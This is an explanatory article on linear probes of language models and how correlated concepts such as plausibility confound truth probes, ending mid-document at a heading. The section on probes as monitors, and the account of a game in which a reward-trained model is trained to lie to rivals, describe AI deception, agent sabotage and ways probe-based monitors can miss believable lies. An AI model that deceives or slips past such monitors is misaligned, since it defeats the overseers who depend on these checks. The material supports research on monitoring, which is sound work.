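# Separating correlated concepts when probing neural networks

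## What is a probe, and why are its results ambiguous when concepts are correlated?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from the numbers a neural network computes internally. The concept may be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun, or concern content, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers use probes mainly on language models, the networks behind chatbots, to find out what a model represents without relying on what it writes. Probes take little compute to train and often score well, but concepts in real text are usually correlated. True statements mostly sound plausible, and the subject of an English sentence mostly comes near the start. A probe trained to predict truth can therefore score well by detecting plausibility, and researchers can't tell from a high score alone which of the two it detects.

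*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), traces probing to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the "linear classifier probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They applied it to individual layers of a network and found that the classes were easier to separate with a linear boundary in deeper layers.

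### Activations, directions and scores

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers, typically a few thousand) for each token. That vector passes through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the step at layer ℓ of a transformer, the standard design for language models, as

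h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_{ℓ−1} is the vector from the layer below. Attn (attention) brings in information from other tokens, h′_ℓ is the vector after that step, and MLP (a multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Researchers call the result, h_ℓ, the activations, or hidden state, at that layer. Each layer adds to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer can remain in the activations much later, even if no later layer uses it.

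A linear probe turns the activations into a single score,

s(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and predicts "true" when the score is above zero. The weights w₁ to w_d form a vector of their own, and that vector is the probe's direction. Only the position of an activation along the direction matters. Two statements may have very different activations and still get the same score, provided the difference lies at right angles to the direction.

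To train the probe, a researcher collects statements with known labels, runs the network on each one and records the activations at a chosen layer, usually at the last token or averaged over all tokens. The network stays fixed. A fitting procedure such as logistic regression then adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The researcher fits the probe on part of the data, say 800 of 1,000 statements, and measures its accuracy on the other 200. Accuracy on the training statements alone would not show whether the probe had found a real pattern, because a linear probe can fit almost any labelling perfectly, even a random one, when an activation contains more numbers than there are training statements.

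Two figures usually summarise the test. Accuracy is the share of held-out statements that the probe classifies correctly. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, with a tie counting as half. It needs no cut-off between "true" and "false". An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the probe does no better than guessing. An AUROC of 0 means every false statement scores above every true one, so flipping the sign of the scores would make the ranking perfect.

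### A worked example: truth and plausibility

A hypothetical dataset contains 500 true statements and 500 false ones. To a reader who does not check them, 90% of the true statements sound plausible and 90% of the false ones sound implausible.

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| True | 450 ("Paris lies on the Seine") | 50 ("Venus takes longer to spin once than to orbit the Sun") |
| False | 50 ("Sydney is the capital of Australia") | 450 ("Whales lay their eggs in trees") |

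Truth is the target concept, the one the probe is meant to read. Plausibility is a confound, a concept that is correlated with the target in these data and could explain the probe's score. The conflict cases are the 100 statements that are either true but implausible or false but plausible, so judging them by truth gives the opposite answer from judging them by plausibility.

Suppose a probe detects only plausibility, giving 1 to every plausible statement and 0 to every implausible one. It classifies 450 true and 450 false statements correctly, for an accuracy of 90%. The AUROC compares all 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs of a true and a false statement. The probe ranks 202,500 of them correctly (450 × 450), ties on 45,000 and reverses 2,500. Counting each tie as half gives 225,000 out of 250,000, or 0.90. By the usual standards this is a decent truth probe, but it is wrong on all 100 conflict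 cases.

Real probes are more likely to measure a mixture of concepts, which is harder to detect. Klein (2026) argues this in *Decodability Is Not Validity* by comparing two scores, T and T + ½N, where T is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and N is 1 for plausible statements and 0 for implausible ones. Both scores rank every true statement above every false one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But only the second changes when someone rewords a statement to sound more plausible without changing whether it is true.

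Giving plausibility more weight barely lowers the AUROC either. The score T + 2N weights plausibility twice as heavily as truth, so it ranks every false but plausible statement (score 2) above every true but implausible one (score 1). But there are only 50 × 50 = 2,500 such pairs, 1% of the total, so the AUROC is still 0.99.

Klein found the same pattern in a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, using linear probes trained to tell surgeons from nurses in short biographies. Gender was the confound, with the same 90% correlation in the training data as in the example above. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.998, and 65 others were statistically equivalent to it. Klein then changed only the gender of the person described, by editing pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. This moved the "occupation" score by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons and nurses, depending on the probe.

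Conflict cases expose a probe that relies mostly on the confound, but a perfect score on them alone would not prove that a probe doesn't. Klein points out that a probe that reverses the confound, calling implausible statements true and plausible ones false, also gets every conflict case right, though it fails on the other 900 statements.

### Three questions behind one accuracy figure

Someone who reports 90% accuracy for a truth probe may be asking whether the activations predict truth, whether they predict it better than plausibility alone does, or whether the network relies on truth when it produces its output.

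The plausibility-only probe can predict truth from the activations alone. It is right about nine in ten statements from this collection, and in that sense truth is decodable. But this result depends as much on the collection as on the network, since plausibility ratings from a panel of human readers would predict truth just as well.

Whether truth can be decoded separately from plausibility depends on which statements the probe gets wrong. Suppose a network represents truth noisily, so that a probe reading this representation is right 90% of the time whether or not the statement sounds plausible. This probe gets about 90 of the 100 conflict cases right, while the plausibility-only probe gets none. Both probes have 90% accuracy overall, although the first network represents truth and the second may hold no information about it beyond plausibility.

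A network can also hold information that it never uses, and Barez and colleagues mention leftovers from earlier processing as one way this happens. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe on the activations after they have finished training the network on its own task, so the probe's score contains no information about that task. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) demonstrates the difference between holding information and using it. Switching off the components that contributed only to a probe's score made the score collapse but rarely changed what the model wrote. Switching off those that contributed only to the model's output changed the output every time but barely changed the probe's score.

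In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, an essay on the aims of probing, Hewitt argues that what is easy to extract from a network is worth knowing whether or not the network uses it, because people adapt one network to many later tasks and may never look at its original predictions. This is a fair reason to study what can be decoded, but it doesn't resolve the confound. A researcher who only wants to know what is extractable still has to determine whether the probe extracted truth or plausibility. Barez and colleagues list "establishing information presence" among the proper uses of a probe and claims about causes among the improper ones. But when concepts are correlated, the probe's score alone is not enough to show that a particular concept is present.

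### Why held-out data and random labels do not settle the matter

A held-out test cannot show that a probe has learned the wrong concept if the two concepts are correlated in the same way in the held-out data as in the training data. A random 200 of the 1,000 statements will contain about 90 that are true and plausible, 10 true and implausible, 10 false and plausible, and 90 false and implausible. The plausibility-only probe gets about 180 of them right, which is 90% again. Repeating the split, or collecting another 10,000 statements in the same way, only makes the 90% more precise. Held-out tests detect when a probe has learned patterns that occur in the training data by chance, but the link between truth and plausibility is present in the held-out data too. The problem would show only if the mix of statements changed. The probe's accuracy would fall to 50% with equal numbers of the four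 kinds of statement, and to 10% with the correlation reversed.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a case in which the correlation is perfect. In a simple game, a language model receives a secret bit (0 or 1) and is instructed to report it correctly to an ally and to report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained truth probes only on conversations with the ally, where the true bit always matches the answer the instruction calls for. As a result, neither the training data nor a held-out set of ally conversations contains any conflict cases.

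Two such probes, trained under different wordings of the instructions, both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly under one of those wordings. On rival conversations with that same wording, one probe had an AUROC of 0.986 for the true bit and the other had 0.080. The prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth in those conversations, so the second probe would have an AUROC of 0.920 for the prescribed answer. The game is artificial because the prompt states the secret outright, but it shows that probes with perfect held-out scores can give nearly opposite results when the truth and the prescribed answer differ.

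Another well-known safeguard is the control task, from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The worry at the time was that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself instead of reading the answer from the network. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. Grammar is of no help in this task. A probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and measured it on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

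| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and was far better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer the linear one. Researchers still use this measure. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) tracks the selectivity of probes for 12 concepts throughout a model's training.

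Control tasks do not test for correlated concepts, however, because random labels are unrelated to both plausibility and truth. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from words to whole sentences, but suppose each of the 1,000 statements gets a random label. No statement occurs twice, so memorising labels does not help on held-out statements, and any probe gets about 50% of them right. The plausibility-only probe then has a selectivity of 90 − 50 = 40 points, even though it is wrong on every conflict case. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target. That inference is safe only where no confound could have produced the same score, and in the same survey they warn that a part-of-speech probe may be detecting word frequency instead.

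*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) adds the missing comparison for a related problem, detecting test questions that a model has seen in training. Collections of seen and unseen texts often come from different dates, so they differ in topic and style. Braun cites earlier work in which a classifier with no access to the model separated such collections well. Braun's protocol therefore keeps the random-label control and also compares the probe with the strongest classifier one can build from the surface differences between the texts.

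### Probes as monitors, and three remedies

These distinctions matter in practice because several groups propose using probes to monitor AI systems for dishonesty. Probes need little extra computation because the network computes its activations anyway, and they may detect things the model does not write down. The deception team at FAR.AI, a research organisation, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that such methods are more promising than watching outputs. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), the best probe on each AI agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage had begun than a separate language model acting as monitor did, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But a probe that had learned plausibility instead of truth would fail on believable lies, which matter most. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists negation, the probability of the text, deception-related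 scenarios and writing style among the things earlier probes had detected.

Researchers have three main ways to separate a target concept from a confound. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the probe the confound as an input and measures how much adding the activations improves the prediction. Residualising uses a regression on the confound to predict the activations or the probe's scores, then subtracts that prediction. The third way is to build a dataset in which the concepts disagree. To separate truth from plausibility, for example, the dataset would ideally contain true and false statements that are each half plausible and half implausible, with all four combinations equally common, so that a probe that detects only plausibility predicts truth no better than chance.

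## Why does a probe pick up a correlated concept?

A probe's training labels are its only information about the target concept, so it can also give weight to a confound that predicts those labels. The amount of weight depends on how often the confound agrees with the target in the training data, how clearly the activations represent each concept, and the fitting method.

### When the two labels always agree

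If two labels agree on every training example, they are the same list of zeros and ones, so fitting a probe to either is the same calculation. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In the game with the secret bit, a probe trained only on ally conversations is therefore as much a prescribed-answer probe as a truth probe.

In conversations with the rival, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival conversation where the true bit is 1, and s₀ its score on one where the true bit is 0. Then

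AUROC for truth = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

One of the three cases must hold for any pair, so the AUROC for truth and the AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to exactly 1. This follows from the labels, whatever the network computes. An AUROC near 0 for truth is therefore the same result as an AUROC near 1 for the prescribed answer, and does not by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

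Jayabahu tested this on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, after training it with rewards for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals. The trained model lied in every rival conversation tested. In this version of the game, the model answers with a letter, and each conversation assigns letters to the two bit values afresh, so the letter carries almost no information about the prescribed bit. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on held-out rival conversations, averaged over three training runs of the model. Jayabahu trained a second probe on the same layer, using both ally and rival conversations labelled with the true bit. It had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same held-out activations in all three runs.

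So the true bit was still linearly decodable. The second probe cannot have computed it from the prescribed answer and the listener's identity, because the true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of answer and identity reproduces that pattern.

The comparison is limited because the mixed probe had about twice as much training data (700 conversations against roughly 350), and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal amounts. More ally conversations could not have helped the probe distinguish the two labels, but they might have changed which one it tracked.

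The other limit is that the system prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. Jayabahu also tried a variant in which the model must infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In that variant, a mixed probe on Gemma stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, while the stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying in the variant. But three attempts to train a model to lie only to rivals about an inferred bit all failed, so the main result still depends on the stated bit.

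When two concepts are perfectly correlated in the training data, a probe may follow either one. Two other reward-trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Even in the Gemma model, ally-trained probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 for truth at earlier layers before reversing at later ones.

### Refitted and frozen probes

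This ambiguity also complicates comparisons between prompts or versions of a model. If researchers train a new probe for each one, a change in the AUROC may come from the activations or from the new probe.

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights unchanged, 15 wordings of the instruction about rivals and used one as the reference. For each of the other 14, Jayabahu scored the rival conversations with two probes, one refitted on that wording's ally conversations and one fitted once on the reference wording and then frozen. The frozen probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, which suggests that none of the wordings reversed the model's representation of truth, even though the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The results in the previous section, 0.080 and 0.986, come from the wording with the largest gap between the two probes.

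Differences in behaviour did not explain the spread either. The model lied to rivals at almost the same rate under two of the wordings (80.3% and 80.5%), yet the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

A frozen probe can perform worse than a refitted one. Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the game with a stated bit to the reward-trained Gemma model on the inferred bit, and the AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Probes refitted on the inferred bit reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results for both frozen and refitted probes.

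### When the confound improves the prediction

Most datasets contain some conflict cases, where the labels for the target and the confound differ. The probe may still put weight on the confound, most obviously when this makes its predictions more accurate.

In the earlier example of 1,000 statements, plausibility matches truth 90% of the time. Suppose the network also represents truth, but noisily, so this representation is right for only 80% of statements, whether or not they sound plausible. The two signals disagree when only plausibility is right, which happens for 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of statements, or when only the truth representation is right, which happens for 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The most accurate rule is therefore to follow plausibility whenever they disagree. This rule ignores the truth representation, so it gives the same answers as the plausibility-only probe, even though the network does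 represent truth.

### Why a perfect target signal is not enough

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can give weight to the confound even when the target's own features predict every label correctly and the confound therefore cannot improve accuracy.

Their Lemma 3.1 concerns the probe with the widest margin, which is the linear boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training example. Logistic regression approaches this boundary if the labels are perfectly separable and training continues long enough without a penalty on large weights. The lemma assumes that the activations split into separate blocks of numbers for the target, z_t, and the confound, z_c, both centred on zero. It also assumes that a linear boundary using z_t alone classifies every training example correctly. On the examples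 nearest to the widest-margin boundary of this kind, z_c must separate the labels too, but it may fail on all the others.

The proof starts from the best probe that uses only the target, with score w·z_t, and shows that tilting it slightly towards the confound widens the margin. Kumar and colleagues scale w so that the nearest examples score exactly 1 on the correct side of the boundary, then consider

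s(z) = α (w·z_t) + ‖w‖ √(1 − α²) (e·z_c)

where α is slightly below 1 and e is a direction of length 1 that separates the nearest examples by the confound. The new weight vector has the same length as the old one, so a higher score on the correct side means a greater distance from the boundary.

For a nearest example, the score on the correct side changes from 1 to α + ‖w‖ √(1 − α²) β, where β is the confound's contribution and is positive by assumption. Setting α to 0.99 reduces the first term by 0.01 and adds 0.14‖w‖β. Setting it to 0.999 reduces the first term by 0.001 and adds 0.045‖w‖β. The reduction shrinks faster than the addition, so however small β is, some tilt raises the score above 1. The remaining examples started farther from the boundary, and a small enough tilt keeps them beyond the old margin even if the confound lowers their scores. Every example now lies outside the old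 margin, so the target-only probe did not have the widest margin.

Kumar and colleagues also proved a converse for the case where the target occupies a single number. If a widest-margin probe gives weight to the confound, the confound must be right on all of the nearest examples. Such a probe gives less weight to the target than the clean probe does, so each of these examples would fall short of the required margin unless the confound made up the difference. The lemma shows that the confound's weight is not zero, but not how large it is. As a later section examines, removing the probe's direction from the activations can therefore also damage features other than the target.

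### Four points in two dimensions

Two features are enough to show the effect. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let n be +1 for plausible statements and −1 for implausible ones. The label is t, so a probe can reach perfect accuracy using t alone.

When truth (t) and plausibility (n) never conflict in the data, the only points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A boundary based on t alone is 1 unit from each point, while the diagonal boundary t + n = 0 is √2, or about 1.41, units from each. The widest-margin probe therefore weights truth and plausibility equally.

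The conflict cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the diagonal boundary passes through both. If the probe's direction makes an angle θ with the truth axis, its boundary lies a distance of cos θ + sin θ from the agreeing points and cos θ − sin θ from the conflict cases. The smaller of these distances is greatest at θ = 0, so the widest-margin probe ignores plausibility. Adding only one conflict point would be enough, because the margin depends on which points occur, not how often.

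This result holds only if the conflict cases are as close to the boundary as the other points. If the network represents truth more strongly in the conflict cases, so that they lie at (2, −1) and (−2, 1), the widest-margin probe gives plausibility half as much weight as truth. Its margin grows from 1 to 1.34.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) explain why real data tend to look like this. They observed that separating a larger collection of images takes a longer weight vector, and suspect that larger collections contain more of the rare, difficult examples. Conflict cases are few, so they are less likely to include difficult ones and tend to lie farther from the target-only boundary. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they added a two-valued feature correlated with the digit's class, then reversed the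 correlation at test time. The stronger the original correlation, the lower the widest-margin classifier's accuracy after the reversal.

### What a regularised logistic probe does

In practice, researchers usually fit logistic probes with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Here the number of conflict cases does matter. Suppose 90% of statements are agreeing points and 10% are conflict cases, with all four points at their original positions. Let a be the weight on truth, b the weight on plausibility and λ the strength of the penalty. The fitting procedure minimises

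L(a, b) = 0.9 ln(1 + e^−(a+b)) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^−(a−b)) + (λ/2)(a² + b²)

The first term comes from the agreeing statements, the second from the conflict cases. At b = 0, where the probe ignores plausibility, the gradient with respect to b is

∂L/∂b = −0.9 σ(−a) + 0.1 σ(−a) = −0.8 σ(−a)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which is always positive. The gradient is therefore negative for every value of a, so a probe with no weight on plausibility can always reduce its loss by adding some. Because L is bowl-shaped, its minimum must lie where b is positive. Solving for that minimum gives these weights:

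| Penalty λ | Weight on truth | Weight on plausibility | Ratio of plausibility to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 2.98 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 | 4.83 | 0.92 | 0.19 |

All four probes classify every statement correctly, including the conflict cases, because each gives truth more weight than plausibility. But their scores also depend on plausibility. With λ = 0.1, the probe mixes the two in the same proportion as the score T + ½N from the previous section. The penalty discourages a large weight on truth, while some weight on plausibility adds little to the penalty and moves the score further in the correct direction for 90% of the statements.

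Weakening the penalty reduces plausibility's share, but only slowly. Stopping training early has an effect similar to a penalty's. Nagarajan and colleagues analysed the same four points under gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps. If the two concepts agree in a fraction p of the examples, the first step from zero adds weight to the confound in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 here. Over later steps, the confound's share shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(training time).

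To isolate this effect in neural networks, researchers built a set of images in which an added feature was unrelated to the class. They then duplicated the images where the feature and class agreed until those outnumbered the images where they conflicted ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so they leave the margin unchanged, but the networks trained on the duplicated set still relied more on the added feature.

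### Difference of means and logistic regression

Another method, called mass-mean or difference of means, finds a direction by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. It needs no step-by-step fitting. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both this method and regularised logistic regression.

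In the 90/10 example, the average true statement is at (1, 0.8) and the average false one is at (−1, −0.8). Their difference is (2, 1.6), so plausibility gets 0.8 times the weight of truth. In general, this factor is 2p − 1, where p is the fraction of statements in which the two concepts agree. It would be 0.4 if they agreed in 70% of statements, and zero if they agreed in half. Collecting more statements of the same kind doesn't change the factor. Balancing the four combinations of truth and plausibility reduces it to zero. So does pairing examples that differ only in the target concept, because subtracting one from the other cancels everything they share.

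On these four points, logistic regression gives plausibility a smaller share than difference of means does at every penalty in the table. But this depends on truth being represented perfectly. Suppose instead that the truth reading x has normally distributed noise with variance v around +1 or −1, while plausibility has no noise. The log-odds that a statement is true are then

(2/v) x + (ln 9) n

With enough data and no penalty, logistic regression recovers these weights, giving plausibility about 1.1v times the weight of truth, which is 0.11 for a variance of 0.1 and 1.1 for a variance of 1. Difference of means gives a ratio of 0.8 in both cases, because averaging removes the noise. Neither method is safer in general, since logistic regression gives plausibility less relative weight than difference of means in the first case and more in the second.

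Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions even when there is no confound. Suppose statements also vary along a feature f, such as topic, that is uncorrelated with truth but whose direction isn't at right angles to the truth direction. Difference of means still finds the truth direction because f averages out, but logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from f.

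For example, let truth contribute ±1 along (1, 0), and let f contribute ±2 along (0.6, 0.8), with all combinations equally common. Difference of means gives (1, 0). The true statements score 2.2 and −0.2 along that direction and the false ones score 0.2 and −2.2, so the AUROC is only 0.75. The widest-margin direction is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to f's direction. Every true statement scores 0.8 along it and every false one scores −0.8, so the AUROC is 1. This direction classifies better, but it is 37 degrees away from the direction in which the network represents truth, and adding it to the activations would change f as well as truth.

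The angle between the two directions can be much larger. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction representing a feature can be almost at right angles to the direction used to read it out. However, the two must be closely aligned if both vectors have lengths near 1.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) develops the idea that pairs of statements with opposite truth values can recover the directions for both truth and f. If both statements in a pair have the same value of f, subtracting one from the other leaves only the truth direction. Adding them cancels truth and leaves only variation along f, so the direction with no remaining variation best separates the classes.

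The mathematical link between the two methods is the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how activations vary among statements with the same label. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give the AUROC of any direction w when both classes are normally distributed with the same Σ:

AUROC(w) = Φ( w·Δ / √(2 wᵀΣw) )

Here Δ is the difference of means and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The AUROC is highest when w = Σ⁻¹Δ, which gives less weight to directions where activations vary a lot within a class. Marks and Tegmark apply the same correction when they test a difference-of-means probe on data like its training set. They prove that the corrected direction matches the one logistic regression finds, given unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes. On new kinds of data they use the uncorrected direction, because activations may vary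 differently there.

They also tested which direction has more influence on a model's output. They added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about the meanings of Spanish words, and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. For probes trained on statements about cities, the effect in LLaMA-2-13B was 0.77 with difference of means and 0.13 with logistic regression, although the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the effects were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.55.

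A direction can have a strong effect and still be confounded. Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference-of-means direction from text that was neither true nor false and differed only in how likely its last word was. This direction had an effect of 0.70 in the 13B model, nearly as large as the truth direction's. They suggest this may be because truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements.

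## What do the activations add once the confound is known?

A truth probe can score 90% on the 1,000 statements by reading plausibility from the activations. If the probe already receives the plausibility label as an input, reading it from the activations gains nothing, so any further improvement should come from something else. Hewitt and colleagues built conditional probing on this idea. It has three steps:

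1. Train a probe to predict the target from a baseline B alone. Here B is the plausibility label.
2. Train a second probe of the same kind on B joined to the activations, as one longer list of numbers.
3. Subtract the first probe's held-out performance from the second's.

The more common comparison trains one probe on B and another on the activations alone, which penalises the activations for lacking anything that B contains. Hewitt gives the example of a sentence that uses "record" once as a noun and once as a verb. A baseline probe that sees each word out of context tags both uses the same way and gets 75% of the sentence right. Now suppose a representation encodes a word's part of speech only when it is not the usual one for that word. A probe on this representation gets 25% right, which is 50 points worse than the baseline. But a probe with both inputs gets everything right, so the conditional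 gain is 25 points.

### Measuring the gain in bits

The activations can add information without improving accuracy. The previous section's noisy truth representation was right for 80% of statements. Adding it to plausibility leaves the probe's accuracy at 90%, because the best rule is still to follow plausibility. But it changes how confident the probe should be, since plausibility is right 97% of the time when the two signals agree and only 69% of the time when they disagree.

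Hewitt and colleagues capture such differences by scoring the probability that a probe gives to the correct label. If that probability is p, the probe's loss is −log₂ p bits. The best probe that uses only plausibility gives 90% probability to the label that plausibility suggests. Its loss is 0.152 bits on each of the 900 statements where that label is correct and 3.322 bits on each of the other 100, for an average of 0.469 bits. Adding the noisy truth representation lowers the average by 0.105 bits, to 0.364, even though accuracy stays the same.

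The theory behind this measure is V-information, or usable information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. V is the family of probes that the researcher allows, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains about a label Y after seeing an input R is the lowest average cost that any probe in the family can reach:

H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[R](Y)

Here f[R](Y) is the probability that probe f gives to the correct label. Hewitt and colleagues extended the theory to several inputs and defined the conditional gain as

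I_V(activations → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, activations)

Suppose the probes in the running example leave these amounts of uncertainty:

| Input to the probe | Uncertainty about truth (bits) |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Plausibility | 0.469 |
| Activations | 0.50 |
| Plausibility and activations | 0.20 |

The separate comparison gives 0.469 − 0.50 = −0.031 bits, which suggests that the activations hold less information about truth than plausibility does. The conditional gain is 0.469 − 0.20 = 0.269 bits, so the activations remove more than half of the uncertainty about truth that remains once plausibility is known. The two results differ by 0.30 bits, which is how much plausibility improves a probe that already uses the activations.

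If V contained every possible function, V-information would equal Shannon's mutual information. The activations could then never add information to the text, because the network computes them from the text. An encrypted document would also be as informative about its topic as a readable one. Restricting V to simple probes means the activations can add V-information by making a concept easier to read.

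A linear probe can only add the contributions of B and the activations. If B were the prescribed answer in Jayabahu's game, the activations contained only the listener's identity, and all four combinations were equally common, a linear conditional probe would show no gain over B alone, even though the two inputs together determine the true bit.

### Part of speech beyond word identity

Hewitt and colleagues first used the method to study how linguistic information changes from layer to layer. They took B from each network's own input layer, which has one fixed vector per word regardless of context. The confound was therefore word identity, which predicts part of speech well because most words usually have the same one. For ELMo, the 2018 language model from the control-task experiment, linear probes gave these results in bits:

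| Property | Separate, layer 1 | Separate, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (fine-grained) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

With the 17 tags, part-of-speech information drops by 20% from layer 1 to layer 2 in the separate comparison, but by about 9% in the conditional one. Much of the apparent loss was information the input layer already provided. In RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 layers above its input layer, separate probes showed part-of-speech information fading in later layers, but conditional probes showed that the part not available from the input layer persisted much deeper. Conditioning also narrowed the differences between layers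 for grammatical relations but left the trends for named entities and sentiment unchanged.

In theory, the conditional gain can't be smaller than the separate difference, since a probe is free to ignore B. For sentiment at layer 1, however, the conditional gain is slightly smaller (0.17 versus 0.18). This can happen because the probes are trained on limited data and evaluated on held-out examples.

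### Three kinds of baseline

B can be a layer of the network, but it can also be a label for the confound, such as human readers' judgements of plausibility. Other options are a measured quantity, such as the log-probability the model assigns to a sentence, and the output of a second probe trained to detect the confound.

Log-probability is a natural baseline for studying grammaticality. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake, so a model may assign it a higher probability than an unusual grammatical sentence. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on ordinary sentences and on copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On three English benchmarks, the probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than log-probability did.

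They also added log-probability to the probe's inputs and found no consistent improvement. This is the reverse of conditional probing, since it measures what the confound adds to the activations, but it also helps estimate what the activations add to the confound. If the probe does about as well with log-probability as without it, the activations-only probe's lead over log-probability alone is roughly the conditional gain. Adding log-probability likely didn't help because the activations already contain much of this information, since a linear regression on them explained 51% to 73% of the variation in log-probability.

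If truth depends nonlinearly on a continuous baseline such as log-probability, a linear probe cannot use all the information in B. Adding activations that contain a transformed version of log-probability may then improve the prediction even if they contain no new information. Researchers can reduce this problem by dividing log-probability into bins or by letting both probes use a nonlinear function of it.

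The joint probe must also be able to use B in practice. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested whether activations from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning predict whether its eventual answer to a logic question will be correct. These are the AUROCs for 1,164 questions:

| Baseline | Baseline alone | Activations alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
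| Token log-probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| Log-probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 |

In the first row, the probe on both inputs does no better than the probe on activations alone. Kirin traced this to a preprocessing step that compressed 24,576 activation values and a handful of baseline features together. In an earlier set of questions, that step gave the baseline features only 0.011% of the weight. The comparison was meant to measure what the activations add to the baseline features, but in effect it compared the two separately. For the second row, Kirin compressed only the activations and added the baseline features afterwards.

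The gain fell from 0.153 to 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109) with the larger baseline, which includes proof depth, prompt length and other features related to a question's difficulty. Some of the fall may come from the corrected preprocessing. A separate comparison would have put the gain at only 0.002.

Kirin also controlled for difficulty more directly, by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so this comparison did not show that the activations contained anything beyond the visible text.

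### An imperfectly measured confound

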